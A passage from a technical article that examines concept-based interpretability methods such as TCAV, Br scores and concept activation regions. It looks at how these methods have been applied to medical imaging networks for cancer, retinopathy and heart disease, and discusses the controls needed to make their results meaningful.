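where $\hat{\mu}$ is the mean of the sensitivities and $\hat{\sigma}$ their standard deviation. With an $R^2$ of 0.6, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, Br is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With an $R^2$ of 0.05 and the same sensitivities, it is only 0.025. A positive score means that more of the quantity tends to raise the output, and a negative score that it tends to lower it.

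Including $R^2$ is an improvement because it lowers Br when the vector does not represent its concept. Graziani and colleagues introduced Br partly because the TCAV score does not reflect the magnitude of the sensitivities, but dividing the mean sensitivity by the standard deviation removes that magnitude. If every sensitivity were a hundred times smaller, the mean would be 0.002, the standard deviation 0.004, and Br still 0.3. The ratio measures how consistent the effect is, which is roughly what TCAV measures. If the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, a mean half a standard deviation above zero corresponds to a TCAV score of 0.69.

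The last step is to divide all the scores by the largest absolute value among them, so that they lie between −1 and 1. Each score then depends on the rest of the list. Suppose an auditor tests two concepts and gets 0.3 and 0.1, which become 1 and 0.33. If the auditor adds a third concept that gets −1.2, the first two scaled scores drop to 0.25 and 0.08, although the network has not changed. Some concept always scores 1 or −1, even if the network barely responds to anything on the list. *Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) says that a score near 1 can count as large if the list is reasonably large. However, a long list of irrelevant concepts would not help. It is safer to report the unscaled scores as well.

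The ratio is also unreliable when the sensitivities hardly vary. *Concept attribution* acknowledges that Br goes to infinity when the standard deviation is zero. This happens at the last layer before the logits, where every image has the same sensitivity.

The failure is harder to spot in a network with only two classes, because Graziani and colleagues differentiate the probability $p$ rather than the logit. The sensitivity is then the logit's sensitivity multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. The sensitivities therefore vary at the last layer, but only because the network is more confident about some images than others. That variation is the same for every concept, so the ratio $\hat{\mu}/\hat{\sigma}$ is too, apart from its sign. After scaling, Br ranks the concepts by $R^2$ alone, which measures how well each concept can be decoded, although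 Br is supposed to measure the concept's influence on the output.

An experiment in *Concept attribution* looks like a case of this. The network had one hidden layer and told handwritten ones from zeros.

| Measure | $R^2$ | TCAV | Br |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 0.95 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Eccentricity (how elongated the digit is) | 0.91 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Perimeter | 0.91 | 0 | −0.92 |

The TCAV scores are all either 0 or 1, and the sizes of the Br scores roughly follow $R^2$. A TCAV score of 0 is as clear a result here as a score of 1, although the paper concludes that TCAV identified only eccentricity as relevant.

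### Nuclei in breast cancer

Graziani and colleagues first tried the method on a network that detects breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. They took more than 40,000 small patches from slides in two public collections, Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, and trained a ResNet101 to tell tumour from non-tumour tissue. Its validation accuracy was 92.4%. A competing classifier using about 600,000 patches had reached 98.7%.

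The measurements came from a different dataset, in which people had outlined more than 21,000 nuclei by hand. The team cut 300 patches from the dataset's breast tissue slides and computed six averages for each. Three describe the shape of the nuclei: area, eccentricity and the Euler coefficient, which is the number of separate objects minus the number of holes in them. The other three describe the texture inside the nuclei: contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ a lot; correlation, which is high when one pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's; and angular second moment, which is high when the texture is uniform. The measures stand for nuclear pleomorphism, the variation in nuclei that pathologists assess when they grade breast cancer with the Nottingham system.

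The team then computed sensitivities on 300 patches from Camelyon17. Contrast had a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25, so more contrast tended to raise the tumour probability. Correlation had a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1, so higher correlation lowered the probability in nearly all patches. The table shows the p-values from t-tests over 30 repetitions. It also shows the scores that Graziani and colleagues reported for this application in 2020, after they dropped the two measures that the network had not encoded well.

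| Measure | p-value, TCAV (2018) | p-value, Br (2018) | TCAV (2020) | Br (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Correlation | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −1 |
| Angular second moment | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Eccentricity | 0.02 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Euler coefficient | 0.01 | 1.0 | – | – |

The Euler coefficient is the best argument for Br. Its $R^2$ varied widely between repetitions and averaged about zero, which suggests that its RCVs were little more than random directions. It still passed the TCAV test at the study's threshold of 0.01, whereas its Br score was close to zero, which ruled it out. Checking $R^2$ first would have been enough to discard the measure, but not every analyst does so.

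The two strongest results, for the texture measures contrast and correlation, may be a single finding. When pixel pairs are counted symmetrically, as is usual, contrast equals $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance in brightness and $\rho$ is the correlation. At a given variance, higher contrast therefore means lower correlation. Graziani and colleagues consider the results consistent with the Nottingham system because it treats hyperchromatism (unusually dark nuclei) as a sign of abnormality. The match is loose, because contrast measures differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not how dark they are.

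A pathologist would probably ask about area first, because larger nuclei get a higher grade. The two scores disagree on it. By the TCAV score, larger nuclei raise the tumour probability in only 34% of patches, but Br is positive, so the average effect is an increase. Both can be true if the effect is strong in a minority of patches. The result does not support a simple statement that the network treats large nuclei as a sign of cancer, and reporting only one score would have hidden the disagreement.

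### Better regressions, and vessels in premature babies

Much of *Concept attribution* is about improving the fit. The first change is pooling, which replaces each grid of activations with its average or maximum. A layer with 512 grids then yields 512 numbers instead of 100,352. The second is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights:

$$\min_w \; \sum_j \big(c_j - w \cdot f_l(x_j)\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

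A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the weights more, which makes it harder for the regression to fit noise.

In a late layer of the breast cancer network, pooling activations by their maximum raised $R^2$ from 0.50 to 0.70 for angular second moment and from 0.46 to 0.60 for area. The paper's own results show that the effect of pooling depends on the layer, although the paper concludes that pooling helps for all concepts. In the first layer, averaging lowered $R^2$ from about 0.3 to zero for all four measures. The paper also reports an adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the number of activations in the regression. For the first layer, with 64 pooled activations and 300 patches, this correction reduced $R^2$ for contrast from 0.24 to 0.04. The correction is not valid for later layers, which have more pooled activations than patches.

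The third change extends Br to several classes. This version does use logits, and for each concept it computes a separate score for every combination of an output and a true class. In a retinopathy network, one score would show whether increasing a quantity raises the grade 3 logit on photographs whose true grade is 2, which could help explain overgrading. The paper demonstrates the method on handwritten digits, where a three stretched vertically was more likely to be classified as a nine, a seven or a five.

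The method's other medical application is retinopathy of prematurity. In *Improved interpretability for computer-aided severity assessment of retinopathy of prematurity*, Graziani, Brown and colleagues (2019) found that vessel curvature, diameter and tortuosity were relevant to a network's classification, and suggested using the method to study borderline cases. *Concept attribution* followed up with a network that sorts images into normal, pre-plus and plus, using six vessel measures as concepts. Average vessel diameter reached an $R^2$ of 0.80 in one layer, well above any value in the breast cancer study.

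This is weak evidence for two reasons. First, the network was given black-and-white maps of the vessels, not the photographs, so it had little to encode except vessel shape. Second, the regression pooled images from the two extreme classes, normal and plus. Plus disease means wide, twisted vessels, so any network that separates the two classes will predict diameter fairly well, even if it encodes nothing finer than the diagnosis. The 2019 study fitted the regression within one class at a time, which is a harder and better test. The 2020 results for this disease are also all $R^2$ values, which show that one can decode the measures but don't show that the output responds to them.

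### Radiomics and comparisons between layers

Radiomics turns medical images into large tables of measurements, such as the volume, roundness and texture of a tumour. These measurements are convenient concepts because software can compute them for any image with an outlined lesion. Yeche and colleagues (reviewed by Salahuddin and colleagues) fitted RCVs for radiomic features in networks that classify calcifications and masses in mammogram patches.

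They also proposed a new score, Uniform unit Ball surface Sampling (UBS), meant to be comparable between layers. Raw sensitivities are not comparable because their typical size depends on the number of activations in the layer. In a layer with $d$ activations, the sensitivity along a random unit vector is typically the length of the gradient divided by $\sqrt{d}$. The divisor is 32 in a layer with 1,024 activations and 317 in one with 100,352, so a sensitivity that is ordinary in the first layer can be unusually large in the second. The random directions that UBS is named for provide a common reference across layers.

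*Explainable deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) reports that, by this score, the importance of the concepts varied less across the layers of SqueezeNet, a compact network, than across those of a simpler baseline. The paper takes this to explain why SqueezeNet performed better. Comparing two networks that differ in many ways is not enough to establish that, and a network that relies on a shortcut could respond to it just as consistently across layers.

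Couteaux and colleagues, also in Salahuddin's review, avoid the regression. They studied networks that outline liver tumours in CT scans. Their method changes the input image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the network's response, and recomputes the radiomic features of the outlined tumour after every step. The features that change are the ones the network is sensitive to. Singh and colleagues report that the network was sensitive to brightness and roundness, as expected from medical knowledge. Because the method alters the image itself, it comes closer to testing reliance than a step in activation space does. However, it changes many features at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of one.

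### Continuous labels without measurements

Outlining 21,000 nuclei by hand takes a lot of work, and many findings have no agreed measurement. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) instead gets continuous values from a vision-language model, which turns images and phrases into vectors in the same space. The method computes the cosine similarity between an image's vector and the vector for a phrase such as "ruler", then rescales it to get the concept's value for that image. It then fits a linear regression and computes sensitivities as for an RCV.

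This makes it easy to test a long list of concepts, including shortcuts. But unlike the diameter of a vessel, a similarity has no unit and nobody can measure it directly in the image. If the vision-language model confuses surgical ink with a bluish-white veil, the regression will learn the same error, and $R^2$ may still be high because it only measures how well the activations predict the values supplied. An auditor would want to compare the similarities with a doctor's judgement on at least a sample of images.

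Another quick check is to learn the vector more than once and compare the results. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025), a preliminary study on chest X-rays, uses cosine similarity to compare concept vectors from different batches and datasets with each other and with random vectors. An RCV can be checked the same way, by fitting it separately on two halves of the images and computing the cosine of the angle between the two results. The two vectors can be more similar than chance and still point in quite different directions. With 1,024 activations, two random vectors have a cosine within about 0.06 of zero 95% of the time, so a cosine of 0.3 is clearly not chance. But it corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees, and the output could easily rise along one vector and fall along the other.

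## What have concept tests found in diagnostic networks?

Concept tests on diagnostic networks have mostly given the results one would expect from medical textbooks. A skin cancer network responds to the structures that dermatologists associate with melanoma, and a heart disease network responds to weak pumping. The value of such a finding depends on whether the test could have given a different result, which varies a good deal between studies.

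### Diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues tested only one medical network with TCAV, which grades diabetic retinopathy. Their concepts were findings that doctors use for grading, such as microaneurysms and scars from pan-retinal laser treatment. They do not report which layer they used or how many example photographs, so the test is hard to repeat.

For grade 4, the concepts that belong to the grade had high scores, and a concept with no diagnostic value for it had a low one. This is only partly reassuring, because a finding on the doctors' list can still be a poor basis for a network's grade. Doctors use pan-retinal laser treatment mainly for proliferative retinopathy, so the scars show that someone has already diagnosed and treated the eye. A network that gave grade 4 to every scarred retina would match the list but would not help find untreated patients.

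For grade 1, microaneurysms scored high, as they should. So did HMA, a label that in retinal grading usually means haemorrhages and microaneurysms together, and that Kim and colleagues count as a sign of grade 2. The network also had a known tendency to grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight for grade 1. Kim and colleagues conclude that TCAV may help experts interpret and fix a network's errors.

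This explanation doesn't quite follow from the score. A high score for HMA means that a step towards HMA raises the grade 1 logit, which on its own makes grade 1 more likely. Suppose the network gives a mild case with a few haemorrhages logits of 2.0 for grade 1 and 2.2 for grade 2, and so over-grades it. Suppose also that the haemorrhages contributed 0.3 to the first logit and 0.6 to the second. Following the doctor's wish literally would remove the 0.3, leaving 1.7 against 2.2 and making the error worse. Removing the 0.6 instead would leave 2.0 against 1.6 and correct the error. Explaining the over-grading requires the sensitivity of the grade 2 logit to HMA on grade 1 photographs, the kind of score that Graziani and colleagues later proposed for networks with several classes.

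The HMA score could also have arisen without any error in the model. The test used relative CAVs, so if the comparison pool contained laser scars and new vessels, nearly any milder finding would have pointed towards grade 1. Some screening protocols also allow haemorrhages at the first grade, so an ophthalmologist trained on one of those might have seen nothing wrong with the score. Kim and colleagues consulted only one doctor, so there is no second opinion to compare with hers.

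Summaries of this result tend to omit the awkward finding for grade 1. For example, Salahuddin and colleagues write in their review that scores were high for concepts relevant to a grade and low for irrelevant ones, which is true of grade 4.

### Skin lesions

Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, tested a network that a laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil had built for a 2017 competition. Programs in the competition sorted dermoscopic images into melanomas, melanocytic naevi (ordinary moles) and seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless warty growths). The laboratory's entry combined seven base models and had the best AUROC for melanoma, 0.874. The test covered only one of these models, an Inception v4 network trained on 9,640 images, so the results don't describe the full entry.

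Lucieri and colleagues took their concepts from two public collections with expert annotations. They used 823 images of naevi and melanomas from derm7pt, and the PH² collection, which has 160 naevi and 40 melanomas. They trained each CAV to separate whole images of lesions that have a structure from whole images of lesions that lack it, instead of using random pictures as the negatives. They repeated the training 20 times per concept at one intermediate layer, with a new random split each time. For comparison, they trained 50 random CAVs, each on 1,000 images from a separate archive with randomly assigned labels. They then compared the two groups of TCAV scores using a two-sided t-test with a threshold of 0.05.

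On derm7pt, every concept's classifier was clearly more accurate than the random baseline, though Lucieri and colleagues concede that the accuracies might not seem very high. The table shows the scores for naevi. The directions were reversed for melanomas.

| Structure | Positive images | Textbook association | TCAV score for naevus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pigment network (an even grid of brown lines) | 335 | Benign | Above 0.5 |
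| Atypical pigment network | 216 | Melanoma | Below 0.5 |
| Regular streaks (lines radiating from the lesion) | 96 | Benign | Above 0.5 |
| Irregular streaks | 237 | Melanoma | Below 0.5 |
| Regular dots and globules | 300 | Benign | Above 0.5 |
| Irregular dots and globules | 390 | Melanoma | Below 0.5 |
| Regression structures (whitish areas or fine grey-blue dots) | 233 | Melanoma | Below 0.5 |
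| Blue-whitish veil | 182 | Melanoma | Below 0.5 |

On PH², by contrast, many concepts were barely decodable, with accuracies near the random baseline. Lucieri and colleagues attribute this to the small number of positive images, which is plausible, since only 25 images show regression structures and only 30 show streaks. They excluded concepts whose classifiers were less than 55% accurate, which is a lenient threshold given that guessing gives about 50% and Nicolson and colleagues required 90%. The effects of the remaining concepts again agreed with the textbooks. For example, symmetry raised the naevus logit, while asymmetry along two axes and the presence of three or more colours raised the melanoma logit.

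Lucieri and colleagues write in their abstract that the scores suggest the network "indeed makes use of disease-related concepts in the correct way". They go further in their conclusion, claiming that computer-aided diagnosis systems in general can learn and use concepts similar to those of dermatologists. They hope that doctors will trust such systems more as a result.

The evidence supports the claim reasonably well. Nobody had trained the network to name these structures, and all eight in the table had the right sign. If each sign were a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Results from a second collection, with different images and annotations, agreed for the structures where results were available.

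The eight signs are not independent. If the textbooks are right, lesions with irregular streaks, atypical pigment networks or a blue-whitish veil are more often melanomas than lesions without them. A CAV that separates lesions with any one of these structures from lesions without it may therefore point partly from naevus to melanoma. In any reasonably accurate network, a step in that direction lowers the naevus logit and raises the melanoma logit. This alone could make all eight signs correct, even if the network used none of the structures. Comparison with random CAVs does not rule this out, because random labels are unrelated to the diagnosis.

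On derm7pt, the scores for seborrhoeic keratosis resembled those for melanoma, except that pigment networks in general counted against keratosis. So structures that suggest melanoma also raised the logit for a harmless growth. Lucieri and colleagues point to an earlier study that found network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas in keratoses, which may explain the similarity. But the CAVs were trained only on naevi and melanomas, so they may simply point away from naevi and towards both of the other classes.

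One could tell these explanations apart by training a CAV within a single diagnosis, using naevi with irregular streaks and naevi without them. If the score for melanoma stayed high, the evidence that the network responds to streaks would be much stronger.

The make-up of the example sets also affects the scores in a simpler way. Streaks in general counted more strongly against naevus than regular streaks did. This is expected, because 237 of the 333 derm7pt images with streaks show irregular ones, so "streaks" in that dataset mostly means irregular streaks.

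### The heart

Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019), in *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, came closer to separating the concept from the diagnosis. They used heart scans of 10,816 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, of whom 778 had a record of coronary artery disease or a heart attack. Their network received outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle rather than the scans themselves, in three slices at 50 moments of one heartbeat. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and then reconstruct images, turned each moment into 128 numbers. A classifier then predicted the disease from the whole sequence, with an AUROC of 0.78.

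The concepts were five measurements of heart function. For each one, Clough and colleagues ranked 5,000 people without a diagnosis of coronary disease by that measurement. They trained a CAV to separate the 1,000 people with the highest values from the 1,000 with the lowest, at a layer with 64 activations. Because none of these people had a diagnosis, the CAV could not simply separate patients from healthy people. They computed the disease logit's sensitivity to the concept for each of 500 test cases. The usual TCAV score covers only images of one class, but this test included both 70 people with the disease and 430 without it.

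| Concept | Share of positive sensitivities | Mean sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate (how fast the left ventricle fills) | 99.6% | 0.1560 |
| Low peak ejection rate (how fast it empties) | 88.8% | 0.0770 |
| Low ejection fraction (the share of its blood pumped out per beat) | 78.2% | 0.0417 |
| High variance in how much the heart wall thickens | 63.4% | 0.0156 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate (filling when the atrium contracts) | 58.2% | 0.0048 |

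All five had the expected sign. Clough and colleagues conclude that filling and ejection rates had a large influence and that the network identifies clinically relevant features. They report the size of the sensitivities as well as the sign, which is helpful because the means for the first and last rows differ by a factor of about 32, a difference that is not apparent from the percentages alone.

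Clough and colleagues tested neither random vectors nor an irrelevant measurement, so the table has no baseline for comparison. They note that an irrelevant measurement would have a mean of zero, but a single random direction usually gives a value some way from zero. In a layer with 64 activations, a random unit vector typically gives a sensitivity of about an eighth of the gradient's length, which would be 0.06 if the gradients had a length of 0.5. The result for the filling rate would then be well above that of a typical random direction, but the result for the ejection fraction would be below it. The paper doesn't give the length of the gradients, so readers can't tell which of the five results are real.

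The five concepts also overlap. All except wall thickening come from one curve, the volume of the left ventricle over time, and a heart that empties slowly will often also have a low ejection fraction. The network had little to use except shape and movement, just as the vessel maps of premature babies offered little except shape.

An unusual strength of this design is that the autoencoder can turn numbers back into images. When Clough and colleagues moved one real case along the CAV for low peak ejection rate and decoded the result, the contraction of the left ventricle changed noticeably. This is only one example, but it lets a cardiologist see what the vector represents, which a score alone doesn't show. A version they trained on the scans themselves classified slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its reconstructed images were too blurred to interpret.

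A second heart study, which has less to do with diagnosis, is *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021). Janik, Dodd and colleagues examined a U-Net, a network that outlines structures by labelling each pixel. They used data from 100 patients in five equal groups, one healthy and four with different heart conditions. They cut the images into patches, grouped the patches by their activations in the middle layer and treated selected groups as concepts, rather than choosing concepts in advance. One group of patches partly corresponded to the right ventricle. Its TCAV score was 0.48 for patients with an old heart attack, 0.23 for those with a thickened heart muscle and 0.26 for those with an abnormal right ventricle.

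These numbers are hard to interpret. The U-Net has no output for any disease, so the scores describe how it outlines hearts in each group of patients, and textbooks give no expected values for them. The network was also weak at outlining the right ventricle, the structure in question. Its overlap with the experts' outlines, where 100 is perfect, averaged 80 on the training data but only 53 on other patients. Janik and colleagues present the work as a first application of the method to heart scans, which seems the right way to read it.

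### How widely researchers use concept tests

These studies stand out partly because there are few others. In 2021, Salahuddin and colleagues could describe only a handful of applications in medical imaging. Besides those already covered, they mentioned one in which Gamble and colleagues used TCAV on networks that predict the biomarker status of breast cancers.

Little had changed by 2026, at least in the two fields with recent reviews. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, which surveys over 100 studies, describes TCAV as emerging and still largely confined to research. It cites an adaptation for prostate biopsies that finds tissue-level concepts automatically and then scores them much as TCAV does. The review calls concept methods underutilized and attributes this to the effort of annotation, since experts have to label the examples and often disagree.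 Heatmaps dominate the field partly because they need no such labels.

In brain imaging, Rahman and colleagues reviewed about 409 studies from 2017 to 2025 that used some explanation method, and found none that used a concept-based one. None of the search terms listed in the review refers to concepts, so it may have missed a few applications, but concept-based methods are clearly rare in this field. Rahman and colleagues suggest that having to supply sets of examples discourages people from using them. Another obstacle may be that many psychiatric disorders have no visible lesion that a radiologist could name.

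### Tests that could have failed

Nearly all the results so far confirm what the researchers expected. Even the biases that Kim and colleagues found in everyday image classifiers, such as a link between "female" and aprons, confirmed a suspicion they already had. Networks may learn what doctors know, but a test that almost always produces the expected result can't provide much evidence that they do.

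Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a melanoma network relies on irregular streaks. The test gives the expected sign 95% of the time if the network relies on them, but may also do so 80% of the time if it doesn't, because the example images with streaks are mostly melanomas. A confirming result then raises the probability that the network relies on streaks from 50% to only 54%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80). If a better design lowered the 80% to 20%, the same result would raise the probability to 83%. These figures are invented, but they show how much the strength of a confirming result depends on how often the test confirms a concept that the network doesn't use.

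The easiest way to find out is to test irrelevant concepts as controls, as *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* recommends. The retinopathy test included one, a concept that is not diagnostic of grade 4. In the breast cancer study by Graziani and colleagues, the Euler coefficient was an accidental control. It passed the TCAV test although the network had hardly encoded it.

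A good control is easy to decode, comes from the same kind of image and is irrelevant to the diagnosis. For retinopathy, one could test whether the photograph shows a left or a right eye. For the heart network, one could shift the outlines a few pixels to the left. Clough and colleagues randomly shifted their training data by up to five pixels, so position should not matter. If the shift scored as high as the ejection fraction, the result for the ejection fraction would mean very little.

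A more demanding control would be a concept that accompanies the disease but is absent from the input. Smoking causes coronary disease, and smokers' hearts may well pump differently, but an outline of the heart does not show smoking itself. A CAV trained on smokers against non-smokers could still get a high score, which would show how much correlation alone can raise a concept's score.

Researchers can also check a concept test on a deliberately flawed network, because they know the right answer in advance. Kim and colleagues trained such networks on captioned pictures, and Pfau and colleagues trained one on lymph node images with altered contrast. The same could be done for skin cancer by training two networks on the same images, but with a ruler pasted into every melanoma image for one of them. The test should give rulers a high score only in the network trained with the pasted rulers,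 and ideally the analyst would not know which network was which.

Rahman and colleagues describe two standard checks for explanation methods that would also work for concept tests. One replaces the network's weights with random values, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels, which destroys any real link between image and diagnosis. In both cases the explanation should change. If irregular streaks still scored high for melanoma in a network trained on shuffled diagnoses, the score could not reflect anything the network had learned about melanoma. Passing this check would show only that the score depends on training, not that the network relies on streaks.

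Known errors are useful because the concept test can be used to explain a mistake the network actually made. Kim and colleagues tried this outside medicine, with images altered so that a network classified them as zebras with near certainty. One was essentially random noise, and another was a photograph of something else with invisible changes. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras, so the test distinguished incorrect zebra classifications from correct ones.

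A similar comparison could divide the grade 1 photographs into those that the network graded correctly and those that it over-graded as moderate. If HMA caused the errors, the over-graded photographs should show more haemorrhages, and a step away from HMA should lower the grade 2 logit more than the grade 1 logit. If both groups had equally many haemorrhages, the errors would have to have another cause, such as blurred photographs or inconsistent labels.

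## When does a set of example images stand for a medical concept?

Analysts name a CAV after the label on its positive images, such as "irregular streaks", but the linear classifier behind it is trained only to separate those images from a negative set. The name fits only if several assumptions hold. The people who labelled the images must agree on the concept, and the two sets must differ in nothing else. A flat boundary in the chosen layer must be able to separate them. The concept's position in the image must not matter, and the examples must resemble the images being tested. Any of these assumptions can fail in medical images without a warning from the software.

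### Agreement between annotators

Following a consensus of dermatologists, Lucieri and colleagues defined irregular streaks as brown-black streaks distributed irregularly along the edge of the lesion. They concede that such definitions leave much room for interpretation and cite earlier studies in which doctors disagreed about where a mole's border lies and whether a tissue sample showed melanoma.

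An auditor can measure how much doctors disagree about a concept before training anything, by having two of them label the same images independently. Suppose each finds irregular streaks in 50 of 100 images, and their labels agree on 70. If each had picked 50 images at random, they would have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, so these labels would be an unreliable basis for a concept.

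Random labeling mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. If 20% of the labels in each set are wrong at random, the difference between the two averages shrinks to 60% of its length but keeps its direction. The CAV becomes noisier, but adding images reduces the noise. Adding images does not correct systematic mistakes. For example, a dermatologist who already suspects melanoma may be quicker to call a streak irregular, so the label contains part of the diagnosis. Showing the annotators only the edge of each lesion would help. The auditor can also train a separate CAV on each doctor's labels and check whether the scores agree.

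*Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* uses two chest X-ray collections in which software extracted most of the labels from radiologists' reports. A positive label therefore means roughly that the radiologist mentioned the finding, and radiologists may leave out findings that are old or unimportant.

### Differences other than the concept

Suppose an analyst has 100 images with irregular streaks and 100 without.

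| | Melanoma | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| With irregular streaks | 80 | 20 |
| Without irregular streaks | 20 | 80 |

A direction that detects only melanoma puts 80 of the 100 positive images and 80 of the 100 negative images on the correct side of the boundary. Its accuracy is therefore 80%, even though it doesn't detect streaks. Testing on held-out images doesn't expose the problem, because those images have the same imbalance.

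With difference of means, one can write down how much of the diagnosis gets into the vector. Suppose streaks shift the average activations by a vector $s$, melanoma shifts them by $m$, and the two shifts simply add up. Then

$$\bar{a}^{+} - \bar{a}^{-} = s + (0.8 - 0.2)\,m = s + 0.6\,m$$

In a network trained to detect melanoma, $m$ is probably much longer than $s$, so the CAV for "irregular streaks" would mostly represent melanoma.

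*Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) produced a real version of this case with everyday photographs. For each of 148 objects, the researchers trained an ordinary concept classifier on activations from the network ResNet50, using 50 positive and 50 negative images. They ran it on more images without the object until they had 50 false positives, then used these as the positive images for training a second classifier. Although it was trained without any images of the object, the second classifier detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary one. The cosine similarity between the two classifiers' vectors averaged 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

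Some of this overlap is probably harmless, because a lorry that is mistaken for a car has wheels, and wheels are part of the concept "car". But when Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues generated images that strongly activate the vector for "car", the images showed vegetation and stretches of road, which are part of a car's surroundings.

The analyst can fix this by making the two sets alike in everything except the concept. Balancing does this for the sets as a whole. In the table above, the analyst could keep 20 images from each of the four cells, after which the melanoma-only direction is right just 50% of the time. This discards 120 images. The analyst could instead keep all 200 and give each image in the two small cells four times the weight. Each set is then about as informative as 64 equally weighted images, compared with the 40 that remain after discarding.

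In matching, the analyst looks for a lesion without irregular streaks to pair with each lesion that has them. The two should have the same diagnosis, be similar in size and colour, and preferably be photographed with the same camera. This controls several properties at once, but matches quickly become scarce. A large benign lesion with irregular streaks, photographed with an unusual camera, may have none.

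Both remedies cover only properties that someone has recorded. The way the archive was assembled can also undermine them. Doctors tend to photograph and remove moles that worry them, so a benign mole without irregular streaks may be in the archive because something else about it looked suspicious. The two sets could therefore differ in these other signs even among benign lesions. Testing the CAV's classifier within a single diagnosis is still an easy and informative check. If its accuracy drops from 80% on all images to 52% among melanomas, the CAV mostly captured the difference between melanomas and other lesions.

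As a different check, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with a random picture that did not contain the object. The accuracy of the ordinary classifiers fell from 83% to 55%, although the unnatural look of the edited images may explain some of the drop. An analyst could similarly paste lesions onto other patients' skin, which would reveal a CAV that depends on rulers or hair but not one that depends on another structure inside the lesion.

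In *Probing the Probes*, more training images made the classifiers more accurate but hardly improved difference of means, because a few counterexamples have little influence on an average. Difference of means may give the more stable vector, but it reflects every difference between the positive and negative images. It seems safer to choose the images carefully before choosing a method. The negatives should include lesions that are easy to confuse with the positives, such as moles with regular streaks or with hairs across the edge.

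### Concepts that do not lie along one direction

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that a concept need not be linearly separable, even where the classes are. Their example is a network trained to name animals. Training encourages its last layers to separate tigers, lions, cows and zebras, but not necessarily to put the striped animals on one side. Suppose tigers lie around the point (1, 1), zebras around (−1, −1), lions around (1, −1) and cows around (−1, 1). No straight line separates the striped animals from the unstriped ones. Both sets average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero and gives no direction.

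Some dermatology concepts cover more than one visual pattern. "Regression structures", for example, can mean whitish areas or fine grey-blue dots, and a network may well encode the two in different places. A single CAV could then represent only one of them, or a mixture that fits neither. Splitting the concept in two and training a CAV for each is often the simplest solution.

The solution proposed by Crabbé and van der Schaar is to replace the direction with a region. They measure how close two points in activation space are with a kernel $\kappa$, a function that is large for neighbouring points and small for distant ones. For $N$ positive examples with activations $h_i^{+}$ and $N$ negative ones with activations $h_i^{-}$, the concept density at a point $h$ is

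$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_i^{+}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \kappa(h, h_i^{-})$$

The concept density is positive where positive examples are more densely packed than negative ones. In practice, a support vector classifier with the same kernel draws the boundary of the region, because it needs only some of the examples. The region can have several separate parts, so it can include both tigers and zebras even if they lie far apart. TCAR, the counterpart of the TCAV score, is the share of a class's images that fall inside the region.

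They tried the method on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats in electrocardiograms and photographs of birds. With 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept, the curved boundaries were clearly more accurate than flat ones on new data, especially in the last layers. They also compared the TCAR and TCAV scores with the true share of each class that shows the concept. The correlation with that share was 0.99 for TCAR and 0.74 for TCAV on heartbeats, and 0.86 and 0.52 on birds.

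This comparison favours TCAR by design. A TCAR score estimates the share of a class's images that contain the concept, so it will agree with that share if the concept classifier is accurate. TCAV was never meant to estimate this share. If 70% of the melanomas in an archive have irregular streaks, TCAR would be about 0.7 even for a network that encodes the streaks faithfully but whose output does not depend on them. TCAR addresses the objection to linearity, but it measures whether a concept can be decoded from the network rather than whether the output is sensitive to it.

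Crabbé and van der Schaar's medical example doesn't need curved boundaries either. They trained a small network on the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer to predict who would die of it. Using a linear kernel, which gives a flat boundary, they could decode the cancer's grade, from 1 to 5, with 90% to 100% accuracy. They took this to show that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But the network's inputs included the two Gleason scores from which doctors calculate the grade, so it already had most of what it needed to derive the grade.

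To check whether linearity is a problem, an analyst can train a linear and a nonlinear classifier on the same activations and compare their accuracy on held-out images. If the accuracies are similar, the linear boundary loses little. If the nonlinear classifier is much more accurate, that suggests the concept is encoded nonlinearly. But a more flexible classifier is also better at exploiting unrelated differences between the image sets, so the analyst should balance the sets before running this check.

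### The place of a concept in the image

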